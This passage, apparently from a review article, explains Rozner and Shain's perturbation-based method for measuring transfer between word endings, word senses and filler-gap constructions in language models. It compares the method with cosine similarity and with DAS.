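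For multi-token words this sum is too generous, as Kauf and Ivanova (2023) showed in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*. The masked model BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". Any one of these is easy to guess from the other two, even in a sentence where a souvenir would be a surprise. Their solution is to mask the later pieces of the word as well:

log p(souvenir | context) ≈ log p(so | context) + log p(uven | context, so) + log p(ir | context, so, uven)

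On a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs that test grammatical knowledge, this raised RoBERTa-large's score from 86.5 to 87.5. Masking all the other pieces of the word, earlier ones included, lowered it to 85.9.

Rozner and Shain use the corrected version. The correction matters for transfer, even though transfer is the difference between two scores of the same word and a constant inflation would cancel out. When the pieces of a word predict one another, the context adds little to the prediction, so training could change what the model infers from the context while barely changing the score.

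### Why multi-token words do worse

The gap between single-token and multi-token words appears in all five masked models that Rozner and Shain tested on word endings, not only in RoBERTa-large. Across these models, the AUC is between 0.940 and 0.987 for single-token words and between 0.723 and 0.807 for multi-token ones. The amount of transfer also differs. In their regression, it averages 3.32 for same-class pairs when both words are single tokens, and 0.95 when both have several tokens and their final tokens differ.

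Whether a model's tokenizer splits the test words affects comparisons between models. GPT-BERT has the lowest overall AUC of the five models, 0.737, but the highest for single-token words, 0.987. Its overall AUC is close to its multi-token AUC of 0.723, which suggests that its tokenizer splits most of the test words. The low overall score therefore doesn't show that GPT-BERT has learned the distinction badly.

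Rozner and Shain leave open whether perturbation works less well on multi-token words or whether models really have weaker shared representations of them. One reason to suspect the method is that the corrected score leaves the earlier pieces of a word visible when scoring the later ones. If a vocabulary splits "merrier" into "merri" and "er", then "er" is nearly certain once "merri" is visible, whatever the sentence, so its log-probability carries little information about the class. Yet the loss weights every token in the critical region equally.

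The number of masked positions also reveals the word's length in tokens, a limitation that Kauf and Ivanova acknowledge. If "merrier" takes two tokens and "merry" takes one, the two log-probabilities in the margin come from slightly different inputs, so the context is not quite fixed.

Rozner and Shain also let each model read the words unmasked and compared the words' activations by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. At each model's best layer, this separated multi-token words with an AUC between 0.880 and 0.931. So information about the class is present somewhere in the model when it reads such words. This evidence is not conclusive, because the model had the ending as input and the labels determined which layer counted as best.

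Word frequency, rather than the method or the splitting itself, might also explain the weaker results on multi-token words. Vocabularies tend to keep frequent words whole, so multi-token words are rarer on average and the model has had less chance to learn about them. Separating these effects would require comparing words of equal frequency, some split by the vocabulary and some kept whole. Until someone does this, it is safest to choose single-token words where possible and report the others separately. For sentence structure, Rozner and Shain score only the first token of each continuation, although their released code can handle several.

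### Learning rate and number of steps

The learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the weights move. Rozner and Shain used these settings, with learning rates in millionths:

| Model | Word endings: rate | Steps | Word senses: rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| ModernBERT-base | 50 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| ModernBERT-large | 50 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
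| GPT-BERT | 500 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

For sentence structure, they trained Pythia 1.4B for five steps at a learning rate of one millionth. They wrote "epochs" in the first version of their paper and "steps" in the revision. The two are the same here because an epoch is one pass through the training data, which is a single example. The ablations and the replacement-word results are the same in both versions.

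No setting in the table could serve as a default, because the settings differ too much between tasks, even for the same model. Adam's early steps are about as large as the learning rate, so the learning rate times the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move. That limit is about 17 times as high for word endings as for word senses in RoBERTa-large, and 2,500 times as high in GPT-BERT.

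Too little training is easy to detect, because the training example's margin barely changes. Low transfer to other sentences is then uninformative, because the model may have a category for animal ducks that the training has not changed enough to detect. A researcher should therefore first check the diagonal of the grid, which holds each item's effect on itself.

Too much training causes large transfer between items that have nothing in common, and makes the model worse at ordinary text. Rozner and Shain checked for this damage after training Pythia on sentences like "I know who the man liked". They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average surprisal (negative log-probability) per token, on a 10,000-word sample from Wikipedia. It rose only from 23.58 to 23.60, an increase in average surprisal of less than 0.001. This is good evidence that training did little damage to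 the model as a whole, but it can't exclude damage to a rare construction, because a construction that occurs in one sentence out of a thousand contributes almost nothing to the average.

### Where the labels come in

Rozner and Shain chose these settings by trying them on a separate set of labelled examples and keeping the ones with the highest AUC. The intervention is unsupervised because its training example has no label, but the term is somewhat too strong for the whole experiment, which used labels before the final test.

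The learning rate and number of steps can favour one grouping of the test items over another. Unlike the labels of a supervised probe, they cannot specify which sentences belong together, because they apply equally to every item. Suppose that the animal and food senses of "duck" separate best after one step, while sentences about farms and sentences about restaurants separate best after five. A researcher who tuned for word senses would choose one step, and the model would then appear to distinguish senses more strongly than topics.

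To check that tuning had not inflated the scores, Rozner and Shain ran the chosen settings on test sentences not used in tuning. ModernBERT-large's score of 0.871 for word senses comes from these sentences. Settings tuned for "glam" also worked about as well for replacement words not used in tuning, which provides a partial second check. Both checks address overfitting to particular examples, but tuning still favors the grouping that the labels define.

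That preference is weaker in the experiments on sentence structure. Rozner and Shain tuned the settings to separate filler-gap sentences, such as "I know who the man liked", from two other types of sentence. But their main comparison is with a third type, nearly identical sentences without a gap ("I know that the man liked him"), which they did not include as a class in the tuning.

A researcher with no labelled examples could set a target for the training example, such as a rise of 5 in its margin, and use the smallest learning rate that reaches it within a few steps. They could also run several settings and report all the results. If the grouping by sense appears across a wide range of learning rates, the choice among them matters little.

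### What it costs

The work grows with the square of the number of items, because the researcher trains the model separately on each item and then tests the altered model on all the others. Training takes less work than testing. The 98 sentences for word endings need 98 short training runs and produce 9,604 measurements. The word senses need 1,606 runs but only about 136,000 measurements, since Rozner and Shain compare sentences only with others containing the same noun.

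For sentence structure, Rozner and Shain divided the sentences into 34 conditions and trained on five examples from each, which makes 170 runs. They tested each altered model on 25 sentences per condition. Counting the sentences without a gap, this comes to roughly a quarter of a million measurements. They put the time at 15 minutes on one GPU for each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at one point in its training). This was short enough that they could follow Pythia through its training and see when the transfer appeared.

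They contrast this with the 262 hours on two GPUs that DAS took on the same dataset, which comes from Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*. The ratio in GPU-hours is about 2,000 to 1, but the two experiments differed in scope. Boguraev and colleagues trained a separate intervention for every layer and for every position from "who" onwards, and tested each on 400 sentences per construction. Testing took about 250 of the 262 hours. A DAS study restricted to a few layers and 25 test sentences would take far less GPU time, but it would lose some of the information about location that is the main reason for using DAS.

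Counting only training time makes the comparison somewhat fairer. DAS training took about 12 hours on the two GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours, which is still almost 100 times as long as the entire perturbation experiment on one checkpoint.

Perturbation needs more memory than DAS, however, because it stores a gradient and Adam's two running averages for every weight. With 32-bit numbers, a model of 1.4 billion weights needs about 22 gigabytes for the weights, gradients and averages, plus a copy of the original weights to restore after each run. A model 50 times larger would need more than a terabyte.

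### Updating only some layers

Updating only some of the layers would reduce the memory needed and might also show where in the model the transfer arises. Rozner and Shain mention this option but have not tested it. In theory it should work well for very small steps, because transfer is then a sum of contributions from individual weights. A researcher could update the early, middle and late layers in separate runs and see how much each group adds. Freezing the output weights would be especially useful for word senses, because it would remove the transfer that arises in those weights directly from using [duck → glam] in both training and testing.

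With several training steps, the contributions no longer add up exactly, because changing one layer affects the gradients in the others. The researcher would also have to choose a new learning rate for each group of layers, since fewer weights would be changing. Tuning those rates for class separation would make the method depend on labels again.

A layer's contribution depends partly on the activations entering it, so even a clear result would be easy to over-interpret. If most of the transfer between sentences about animal ducks came from layer 10, the model might still have grouped the sentences in layer 4, with layer 10 only passing the grouping on.

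## Measuring transfer between word endings and between word senses

### From a grid of effects to one number

Training on each item in turn and testing each altered model on all the items produces a transfer matrix, with a row for each training item and a column for each test item. The cell in row "taller" and column "smaller" holds the transfer from [taller → tall] to [smaller → small]. With the rows and columns sorted by class, a shared representation should appear as a square block of high values on the diagonal. A row of high values means that training on that item affects every item, while a column of high values means that the item is easily affected whichever item the model is trained on.

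Clusterability (AUC) reduces the matrix to one number by comparing every same-class cell with every different-class cell. Suppose that a small experiment gives these invented values:

| Trained on | Tested on | Same class? | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| taller | smaller | yes | 3.2 |
| singer | teacher | yes | 1.1 |
| taller | teacher | no | 0.4 |
| teacher | smaller | no | 1.5 |

The same-class value 3.2 is higher than both 0.4 and 1.5. The other same-class value, 1.1, is higher than 0.4 but lower than 1.5. The same-class value is higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. A tie would count as half. With 98 words in two classes of about equal size, the calculation takes more than 22 million comparisons.

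Each tested word in this example responds most to its own class. "Smaller" responds more to "taller" than to "teacher" (3.2 against 1.5), and "teacher" responds more to "singer" than to "taller" (1.1 against 0.4). The AUC still falls short of 1 because "smaller" is more responsive overall and the calculation compares cells from different columns. The one lost comparison therefore makes the classes look slightly less separate than they are. A middling AUC can mean that the classes overlap, or only that some items are much easier to affect than others, and the matrix usually shows which.

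AUC also doesn't depend on the scale of the values, so dividing every transfer by 100 would leave it unchanged. This makes it suitable for comparing models that Rozner and Shain trained at different learning rates, or transfer with a measure in other units, but a high AUC does not by itself mean that transfer is large. The researcher should also leave out the diagonal, because every item is in the same class as itself and training on an item affects that item most. With 100 sentences and five equal classes, the diagonal makes up 5% of the same-class cells, which would raise a chance score from 0.5 to about 0.525.

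### Two endings with the same spelling

English has two common suffixes spelled "-er". One turns a verb into a noun ("teach", "teacher") and the other makes an adjective comparative ("tall", "taller"). Rozner and Shain chose 50 words of each kind and found a sentence for 98 of the 100. Every remapping removes the ending. Rozner and Shain then fitted a regression to the transfer between pairs of different words, with three factors: whether the two words belong to the same class, how the tokenizer splits them, and whether the model is trained or has random weights.

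In trained RoBERTa-large, transfer averages 1.73 within a class and 0.003 between classes, and the between-class average is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Transfer is a log odds-ratio, so 1.73 means that training on one word typically multiplies the odds of the stripped form by about 5.6 for another word of its class. These averages give equal weight to four kinds of word pair, defined by how the tokenizer splits the words, regardless of how many pairs each kind contains. Averaging all the cells in the same-class blocks would therefore give a somewhat different number.

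The untrained model shows why the tokenizer has to be in the regression. Its averages are 0.56 within a class and 0.75 between classes, both significantly above zero, though a model with random weights can't know anything about English suffixes. Separating the pairs that end in the same token from the rest explains where this transfer comes from:

| Model | Pair | Same final token | No shared token |
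|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Same class | 1.3 | 1.87 |
| Trained | Different class | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Untrained | Same class | 2.6 | −0.12 |
| Untrained | Different class | 3.3 | −0.08 |

In the untrained model, transfer depends on the shared token, whose output weights both remappings use. Transfer is higher between classes than within them, the opposite of what a category would produce. Large cells therefore appear in both the within-class and between-class blocks, which is why the untrained model's AUC is only 0.518, compared with 0.889 for the trained model.

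The most informative figure in the table is probably the 0.04. A trained model still has a single set of output weights for the token "-er", so "merrier" and a noun split in the same way still have that much in common. Yet the transfer of 3.3 that this produces in the untrained model has almost disappeared. One might suspect that transfer between words of several tokens is simply hard to produce in a trained model, but same-class pairs with the same final token reach 1.3. (The higher figure of 1.87 for pairs without a shared token doesn't mean that sharing a token reduces transfer. That column includes the single-token words, which show the most transfer of all.)

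The untrained matrix also has vertical stripes, meaning that some words respond more than others to any training. If the same stripes appeared in every untrained model, something in the sentences themselves would probably be causing them. Rozner and Shain therefore initialised RoBERTa-large with seven different sets of random weights and compared the resulting matrices, using only words without shared tokens. The matrices were no more similar to one another than they were after their columns were randomly shuffled (p = 0.72), so the stripes seem to come from the particular starting weights.

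The experiment shows that training gives the model a distinction between two groups of words, but not what defines the groups. Removing "-er" from "taller" leaves an adjective, while removing it from "teacher" turns a noun into a verb, so the model could separate the groups by part of speech without representing either suffix. A further test could use comparatives and nouns that lack the ending, such as "The film was worse than the book" [worse → bad] and a sentence with [inhabitant → inhabit]. If training on "taller" affected "worse" as much as it affects "smaller", the shared representation would be of comparatives in general.

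The other four masked models also separate the classes, with AUCs from 0.737 to 0.867, though not equally well for both classes. In GPT-BERT, nouns such as "teacher" affect one another relatively weakly. Rozner and Shain connect this with earlier evidence, from people and models, that endings that make a new word are harder to generalise than endings that only change a word's form. The pattern is clear in only one model, so it is at most suggestive.

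### One noun with several senses

For word senses, the string stays the same, so the class can be identified only from the sentences. Rozner and Shain took their sentences from CoarseWSD-20, a dataset that Loureiro, Rezaee and colleagues built from Wikipedia for *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2020). It covers 20 nouns with two to five senses each. For example, "apple" is a fruit or a company, and "mole" is an animal, a spy, a unit in chemistry, a sauce or a breakwater. The sense labels come from links that Wikipedia editors added, so a sentence in which "apple" links to the article about the company counts as an example of the company sense. Two linguists chose the nouns and senses, and a partly automatic check removed duplicates and noisy sentences.

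The senses were chosen to be easy to tell apart. People who sorted 50 test sentences per noun for Loureiro and colleagues agreed with the labels at least 96% of the time for 18 of the 20 nouns, 90% for "bass" and 86% for "club". A model that failed to separate these senses would be missing distinctions that people make easily, but success is little evidence that it can make finer ones.

Rozner and Shain replaced the noun with "glam" in 1,606 sentences, computed an AUC for each noun, and averaged over the 20 nouns. The table also gives the AUC for cosine similarity between the noun's activations, at the layer where that AUC is highest and at the last layer.

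| Model | Perturbation, untrained | Perturbation, trained | Cosine, best layer | Cosine, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 0.556 | 0.829 | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.553 | 0.871 | 0.801 | 0.769 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.502 | 0.811 | 0.798 | 0.759 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.515 | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.816 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.563 | 0.692 | 0.713 | 0.693 |

All five models separate the senses much better after training than before. GPT-BERT improves least, by 0.13, compared with 0.33 for RoBERTa-large. GPT-BERT's tokenizer may be partly responsible, because it always splits five of the 20 nouns ("crane", "hood", "java", "mole" and "pitcher") into two tokens, and words split into several tokens also did worse in the experiment on endings.

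These scores are good evidence that the models' predictions depend on something that differs between the senses, but it may not be the sense of the noun. Fruit sentences and company sentences also differ in topic, which is usually enough to identify the sense. Loureiro and colleagues trained a simple classifier that averages word vectors and ignores word order. It picked the right sense 90% of the time on average, compared with 66.5% for always guessing the most common sense. The damage from one fruit sentence might therefore spread to another in a masked model because both are about food.

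The low scores of the untrained models don't rule this out. They suggest that exact repetition of words across sentences isn't enough to produce the result, but "juice" and "orchard" only become similar through training. Sentences whose topic suggests a different sense of the word from the one used, such as one about the apples in a technology company's canteen, would help test this.

### Comparison with cosine similarity

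A much cheaper way to build such a matrix is to run the original model once on each sentence, save the activations at the word of interest, and compare every pair by cosine similarity:

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (|h| |h′|)

Here h and h′ are the activations for the word in two sentences, and |h| is the length of the vector h. The value is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Computing it requires no training, and swapping h and h′ doesn't change it.

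Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, had already shown that such similarities carry a good deal of information about senses. They averaged the activations of each sense's labelled examples into one vector, then assigned each new occurrence of a word to the sense with the most similar vector. On sentences from the Oxford Dictionary of English, RoBERTa-base reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 87.7 at layer 11 of 12. DeBERTa-v3 reached 90.5 at layer 7 but only 75.9 at the last layer. The best layer thus differs between models, and accuracy can be much lower at other layers.

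Their measurements also show why a high cosine similarity means little by itself. With sentences from SemCor, a corpus of running text, the average similarity in DeBERTa-v3's last layer was 0.82 for two uses of a word in the same sense and 0.79 for two uses in different senses. At layer 7 the averages were lower, at 0.61 and 0.48, but further apart.

Rozner and Shain use cosine between individual sentences, without sense averages, and score it by AUC in the same way as transfer. For word endings, the results are:

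| Model | Perturbation, all words | Cosine, best layer, all words | Perturbation, single-token | Cosine, best layer, single-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 0.837 | 0.912 | 0.940 | 0.971 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.857 | 0.883 | 0.956 | 0.920 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.867 | 0.868 | 0.957 | 0.915 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.981 | 0.944 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.737 | 0.908 | 0.987 | 0.964 |

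On word endings, cosine at its best layer scores higher than perturbation in all five models when all words are included, though the margin is 0.004 or less in the two RoBERTa models. Perturbation scores higher in four of the five models on single-token words and in three on word senses. With the last layer instead of the best one, perturbation scores higher in every model on word endings and in four of five on senses, with GPT-BERT practically tied.

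The comparison somewhat favors the cosine method, because Rozner and Shain chose its best layer by looking at the labels. Its score is therefore an upper limit on what someone without labels could expect. For word senses in RoBERTa-large, this choice raises the score from 0.816 to 0.889. Perturbation's learning rate and number of steps were also tuned using labels, but on separate sentences.

The model is also given the word itself when cosine is measured, but only a mask in its place for perturbation. This favours cosine on word endings, since the model may be able to identify "taller" as an adjective from the word alone. With senses, the word is the same in every sentence and so doesn't indicate the class, which may be why cosine no longer does better there. Taking the cosine of the activations at the masked position would be a closer comparison.

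Even a perfect cosine score would not show whether the model uses the difference between the activations, and a model may also use a difference that barely affects cosine similarity. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through three autoregressive models. In the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between a word's activations in two contexts was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones, but the next-word predictions computed from those activations kept moving further apart. When Scott and colleagues put the late-layer activations from one context into the other, about 95% of the ten most likely next words matched those of the first context.

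That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because a swap just before the output leaves few layers that could undo it. Some of the sentences are also unsuitable for autoregressive models. In "The bank of the river was muddy", "bank" comes before "river", so the activations at "bank" can't reflect which sense is meant. Still, the broad finding agrees with the DeBERTa-v3 results: in late layers, a small angle between two vectors can go with a large difference in the model's predictions.

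Perturbation recovers about as much of the known classes as a well-chosen layer does, without requiring a choice of layer, and it adds evidence that the distinction between classes affects how the model learns. Rozner and Shain suggest that word senses may have more causal influence than cosine similarity implies, because perturbation separates them more sharply. The AUC comparison is not enough to establish this, because the two AUCs are based on rankings of different quantities and RoBERTa-large shows the opposite pattern.

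### How far this counts as discovery

Rozner and Shain knew the classes in both experiments before they began. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends a method for splitting activations into candidate features without labels. It distinguishes tasks where a known concept is the input from tasks where a concept new to the researcher is the output. Computing an AUC belongs with the first kind because it requires class labels, and the result confirms that a model makes a distinction that linguists already make.

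The matrices also show how transfer varies between pairs of senses, which the AUC does not capture. "Square" has four senses in the dataset: the shape, a company, a town square and a square number. In ModernBERT-large, perturbation separates them with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for last-layer cosine. Rozner and Shain also noticed more transfer between the shape and the town square than between either of these and the company. The labels treat all four senses as equally different, so these differences in transfer came from the model or the sentences.

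"Chair" is a better example. It can mean a seat, or a person or post, as in the chair of a committee. Three sentences at the edge of the matrix showed a different pattern of transfer from the others with their label, and Rozner and Shain concluded that the original labels were wrong. Anyone can check this by reading the three sentences. Such errors are likely when labels come from hyperlinks, because an editor can mistakenly link a professor's "chair" to the article about furniture.

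The graded relations are harder to check. Rozner and Shain report that the archer's and violinist's senses of "bow" seem to interact, and observe that both objects are bow-shaped. But both are also things a person holds, unlike the bow of a ship. People can find a common theme in almost any group of sentences after seeing that they go together, so such an explanation needs to be tested on new sentences.

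*The Loss Kernel* comes closer to discovery in its design. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, sample many slightly altered copies of a network's weights, all of which keep its overall loss low, and record the loss on every item for every copy. Two items count as similar if their losses rise and fall together:

similarity(z, z′) = correlation of loss(z) and loss(z′) across the altered copies

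This method has no wrong answer to learn and no item chosen for training. One experiment used it on a small transformer that had learned to add and divide modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. Additions and divisions formed two clusters, as expected. A third, much smaller cluster contained the problems in which zero is divided by another number, where the answer is always zero and no calculation is needed.

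They also computed the matrix for 10,000 photographs, using an image classifier. The result resembled the hierarchy of WordNet, a database of word meanings, with animals separate from objects and dogs separate from birds. The classifier had learned from 1,000 class labels, so it is not surprising that it grouped dogs with dogs, but those labels didn't specify which classes belong together. Some neighbouring photographs instead shared a texture or a layout, which WordNet has no category for. As with perturbation, the structure was absent before training.

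Language models can yield unexpected groupings too. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks how different kinds of token come to affect a model during training. It reports a circuit that earlier work had described, as well as signs of a new structure connected with counting spacing tokens.

Perturbation could be used in this more open way, but the matrices for word senses are too narrow because each contains only one noun. They can't show whether sentences about Apple the company affect sentences about Square the company. Such an effect would suggest a category of companies that no single noun's labels describe. Testing every sentence against every other would take about 2.6 million measurements instead of 136,000. The researcher would then group the sentences by transfer alone, describe what each group seems to have in common, and use that description to predict transfer to sentences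 not used to form the groups.

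## Building controls for questions and relative clauses

People largely agree on word senses, which made them a convenient test. They agree less about sentence structure, so a researcher who finds transfer between two kinds of sentence can't check it against accepted labels and has to rely on controls. The most useful example is a set of English sentences that Boguraev and colleagues built for a DAS study and Rozner and Shain later reused for perturbation.

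### Seven constructions with a gap

The verb "liked" needs an object. In "I know who the man liked", that object is "who", which stands at the front of the clause rather than after the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty position after "liked" the gap. More words can come between them, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". A model has to keep track of the filler to predict that a full stop can follow "liked" but "him" can't.

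Boguraev and colleagues chose seven constructions of this kind and paired each with a nearly identical sentence that has no gap:

| Construction | With a gap | Next word | Without a gap | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked | . | I know that the man liked | him |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | . | I wonder if the man liked | him |
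| Main-clause question | Who did the man like | ? | Did the man like | him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | was | The boy and the man liked | him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | . | It was clear that the man liked | the boy |
| Pseudocleft | Who the man liked | was | That the man liked | it |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | . | Actually, the man liked | the boy |

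Desai and Nair (2026) note in *Filling in the Mechanisms* that many theories of grammar trace all seven constructions to one abstract mechanism, and that adults process several of them in similar ways. But each construction has its own rules. A main-clause question puts "did" before the subject, a relative clause modifies a noun, and topicalization moves a phrase for emphasis even though the ordinary order would also be grammatical. Linguists therefore disagree about how much the constructions share. This matters for theories of learning, because a learner with one mechanism could use experience with questions to understand relative clauses, while a learner with seven would have to acquire each separately.

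### What the DAS study found

Each construction has four versions, because the missing object can be a person or a thing and the sentence can have one or two clauses. Boguraev and colleagues trained each DAS intervention on 200 sentences and their partners. They scored each swap by a log odds-ratio, which is similar to transfer. In the main experiment, they trained on all but one construction and tested on the one left out.

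The study compared the results with two controls. The first is subject-verb agreement, where "The boy that the man liked" is followed by "is" and "The boys that the man liked" by "are". The second contrasts verbs that take an object with verbs that don't, so "some man liked" is followed by "him" and "that boy ran" by a full stop. In one-clause sentences, the constructions with a left-out phrase scored significantly higher than both controls at every position.

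Their regression shows that the sharing is strongest at the verb. The average score there was 9.06, and including the test construction in the training data added only about 0.5, which was not significant. At the filler, the average was 1.93 and inclusion added about 1.3. So the model seems to process the constructions differently at the filler and much more similarly at the verb. Whether the missing object was a person or a thing mattered more than the construction did. The score at the verb was about 4.3 higher when training and test sentences matched in this respect.

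Boguraev and colleagues also trained on single constructions to see which ones pass their mechanism on to others. They expected common constructions to be the main sources. In a corpus of 16,622 sentences, they counted 504 relative clauses, 308 embedded questions and only 6 pseudoclefts. Embedded questions did pass on their mechanism, and pseudoclefts received a great deal of transfer. But relative clauses passed on little despite being the most common, and topicalization received little despite being as rare as pseudoclefts. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to grammatical differences between these constructions and the rest. This is reasonable, but with only seven constructions, such an explanation is easy to find after the fact.

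### The problem of shared next words

Relative clauses and pseudoclefts have something simpler in common than a gap, which is that "was" can follow both. An intervention that makes "was" more likely after one might do the same after the other, even if the model has no general category of sentences with gaps. Rozner and Shain measure this overlap with a quantity they call critical region similarity:

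similarity(A, B) = Σ min(count of word in A, count of word in B) / max(total in A, total in B)

The sum runs over all the words that can fill the critical region. Suppose that the relative clauses in a dataset continue with "was" 60 times and "is" 40 times, while the pseudoclefts continue with "was" 80 times and "is" 20 times. The smaller count is 60 for "was" and 20 for "is", so the similarity is 80/100, or 0.8. If the embedded questions always continue with a full stop, their similarity to either construction is 0.

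Rozner and Shain found large differences in this similarity between pairs of constructions in the dataset. Overlap in next words could therefore explain some of the transfer in the DAS study, and some of the pattern in which constructions act as sources and receivers. The agreement control can't rule this out, because its continuations for singular subjects have no overlap with those of relative clauses or pseudoclefts. Any construction that shares next words with the training sentences therefore has an advantage over the control in transfer.

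Boguraev and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. Their verb control has the same next words as the embedded questions, so a direction that encoded only "full stop rather than pronoun" should have worked on it too. But this control can't rule out a similar shortcut for "was" or the question mark.

### Subtracting a sentence without a gap

A better control for "Who the man liked" is its own partner, "That the man liked". The context is almost the same, and the researcher can measure the same pair of words after both. Rozner and Shain might train the model on "I know who the man liked" [. → him] and then measure how the odds of "it" against "was" change after each of the two. Baselined transfer is the difference:

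baselined transfer = transfer to the gap sentence − transfer to its no-gap partner

Suppose transfer is 1.8 to the gap sentence and 0.7 to its no-gap partner. Baselined transfer is then the difference, 1.1. A general increase in the probability of pronouns would raise both measurements, so it would mostly cancel. Transfer measures change from each sentence's own starting point, so the arithmetic isn't affected by "it" already being a good continuation of the no-gap sentence and a bad one of the gap sentence.

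DAS can't use this control because it needs both "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked" for every swap, in both training and testing. Perturbation trains only on the gap sentence, so the other sentence can serve as a control.

As a further precaution, Rozner and Shain use different critical regions in training and testing. It is unclear how strictly this can apply to each word, since four of the seven constructions normally continue with a full stop, and an example in their appendix has [. → him] in both. Subtraction is more important as a result, because it removes much of the effect of a shared word.

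However, it can't remove the effect of the filler. "Who" is in the gap sentence but not in its partner, so a training step that changes how the model responds to "who" could produce baselined transfer without any general representation of gaps. The largest values between different constructions are consistent with such an effect: 1.5 from main-clause questions to pseudoclefts and 1.3 in the other direction, 1.3 from "wonder" questions to pseudoclefts, and 1.2 each way between the two types of embedded question. All of these constructions begin their clause with "who" or "what". Topicalization, whose filler is an ordinary noun phrase, shows the least transfer in both directions.

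### Results in Pythia 1.4B

In the fully trained model, transfer from filler-gap sentences to other filler-gap sentences exceeds transfer to no-gap sentences by 0.90 (a factor of about 2.5 in odds) and transfer to the agreement and verb controls by 1.18 (a factor of about 3.3). The comparison with no-gap sentences is more informative because they match filler-gap sentences more closely, and because Rozner and Shain had tuned the learning rate to separate filler-gap sentences from the agreement and verb controls. Perplexity on ordinary text barely changes, which is further evidence that the effect is selective.

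Their comparison with the untrained model allows a further check, which they don't make themselves. Gap sentences might simply be easier to affect than no-gap sentences, whatever the training example. If so, training on the agreement and verb controls should also affect them more. These are the increases in transfer between the untrained and the trained model:

| Trained on | Tested on gap sentences | Tested on no-gap sentences | Difference |
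|---|---|---|---|
| Filler-gap sentences | 1.55 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Agreement and verb controls | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Gap sentences do respond more to unrelated training, by 0.36 compared with 0.20 for no-gap sentences. Subtracting this difference of 0.16 from the 0.90 leaves 0.74. A less favourable calculation assumes that gap sentences are always 1.8 times as sensitive (0.36/0.20). The 0.65 for no-gap sentences would then predict 1.17 for gap sentences, leaving only 0.38 of the observed 1.55 unexplained. This probably corrects too much, because "Once some man ran" may be related to gap sentences, which also have no object after the verb. Some selective transfer remains under either calculation, but the 0.90 may overstate it.

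### When the distinction appears in training

Rozner and Shain repeated the experiment on 13 checkpoints of Pythia. At step 0, before any training, there is little transfer of any kind. By step 512 there is substantial transfer, but it is almost equal for gap and no-gap sentences. It tracks the similarity of the critical regions, and is especially strong between relative clauses and pseudoclefts. Transfer to no-gap sentences begins to fall at about step 1,000, and by step 2,000 it is clearly lower than transfer to gap sentences. By step 5,000 almost no transfer to or from the verb control remains.

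The results at step 512 show most clearly why the no-gap control is needed. A researcher who compared relative clauses and pseudoclefts only with the agreement control at that checkpoint would have found strong transfer and might well have concluded that the model had a shared representation of gaps. Testing the untrained model would not have revealed the mistake, because it shows no transfer. The step 512 checkpoint is close to a stricter control, which would be a model that has learned about words but not about the construction.

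Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found a compatible timetable in the smaller Pythia 1B using activation patching, which replaces a component's whole activation with the one from a partner sentence and requires no training. The effect of patching the residual stream was close to its final strength by step 4,000 for questions after "know", but still below it at step 10,000 for the rarer pseudoclefts. The constructions end up sharing a mechanism, but the model acquires it earlier for some than for others.

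### From one clause to two

The two studies of the original dataset reach different conclusions about embedding. Boguraev and colleagues trained DAS on one-clause sentences and tested it on two-clause sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The swap worked at "who the nurse", before anything in the sentence shows that there is a second clause. Its effect dropped at "said" and then slowly recovered up to "liked". They concluded that transfer across clauses was not strong.

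Rozner and Shain report these averages for baselined transfer in the trained model:

| Training and test sentences | Baselined transfer |
|---|---|
| Both have one clause | 1.12 |
| Both have two clauses | 1.36 |
| One has one clause, the other two | 0.69 |
| Both are missing a person ("who") | 1.36 |
| Both are missing a thing ("what") | 1.04 |
| One is missing a person, the other a thing | 0.77 |

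Rozner and Shain found that transfer between one-clause and two-clause sentences is more than half as strong as transfer between sentences of the same kind, and they take this as evidence of a partly shared representation. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different points in the sentence. Rozner and Shain recorded only the prediction after the last verb, where Boguraev and colleagues also found transfer clearly above chance. Boguraev and colleagues saw transfer drop at "said that the", where the sentence can't yet have a gap, and perturbation as Rozner and Shain used it would miss that drop.

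The last row also gives some evidence that transfer doesn't depend entirely on the exact filler word, since transfer between "who" and "what" sentences still averages 0.77. But "who" and "what" are similar words, so a representation of question words could explain part of this.

The p-values for these averages are all below 0.001, but they are probably too low. The regression treats about 98,000 measurements from the trained model as independent, although they come from only 140 training runs. The sizes of the differences deserve more weight than their statistical significance.

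### Whether later studies agree

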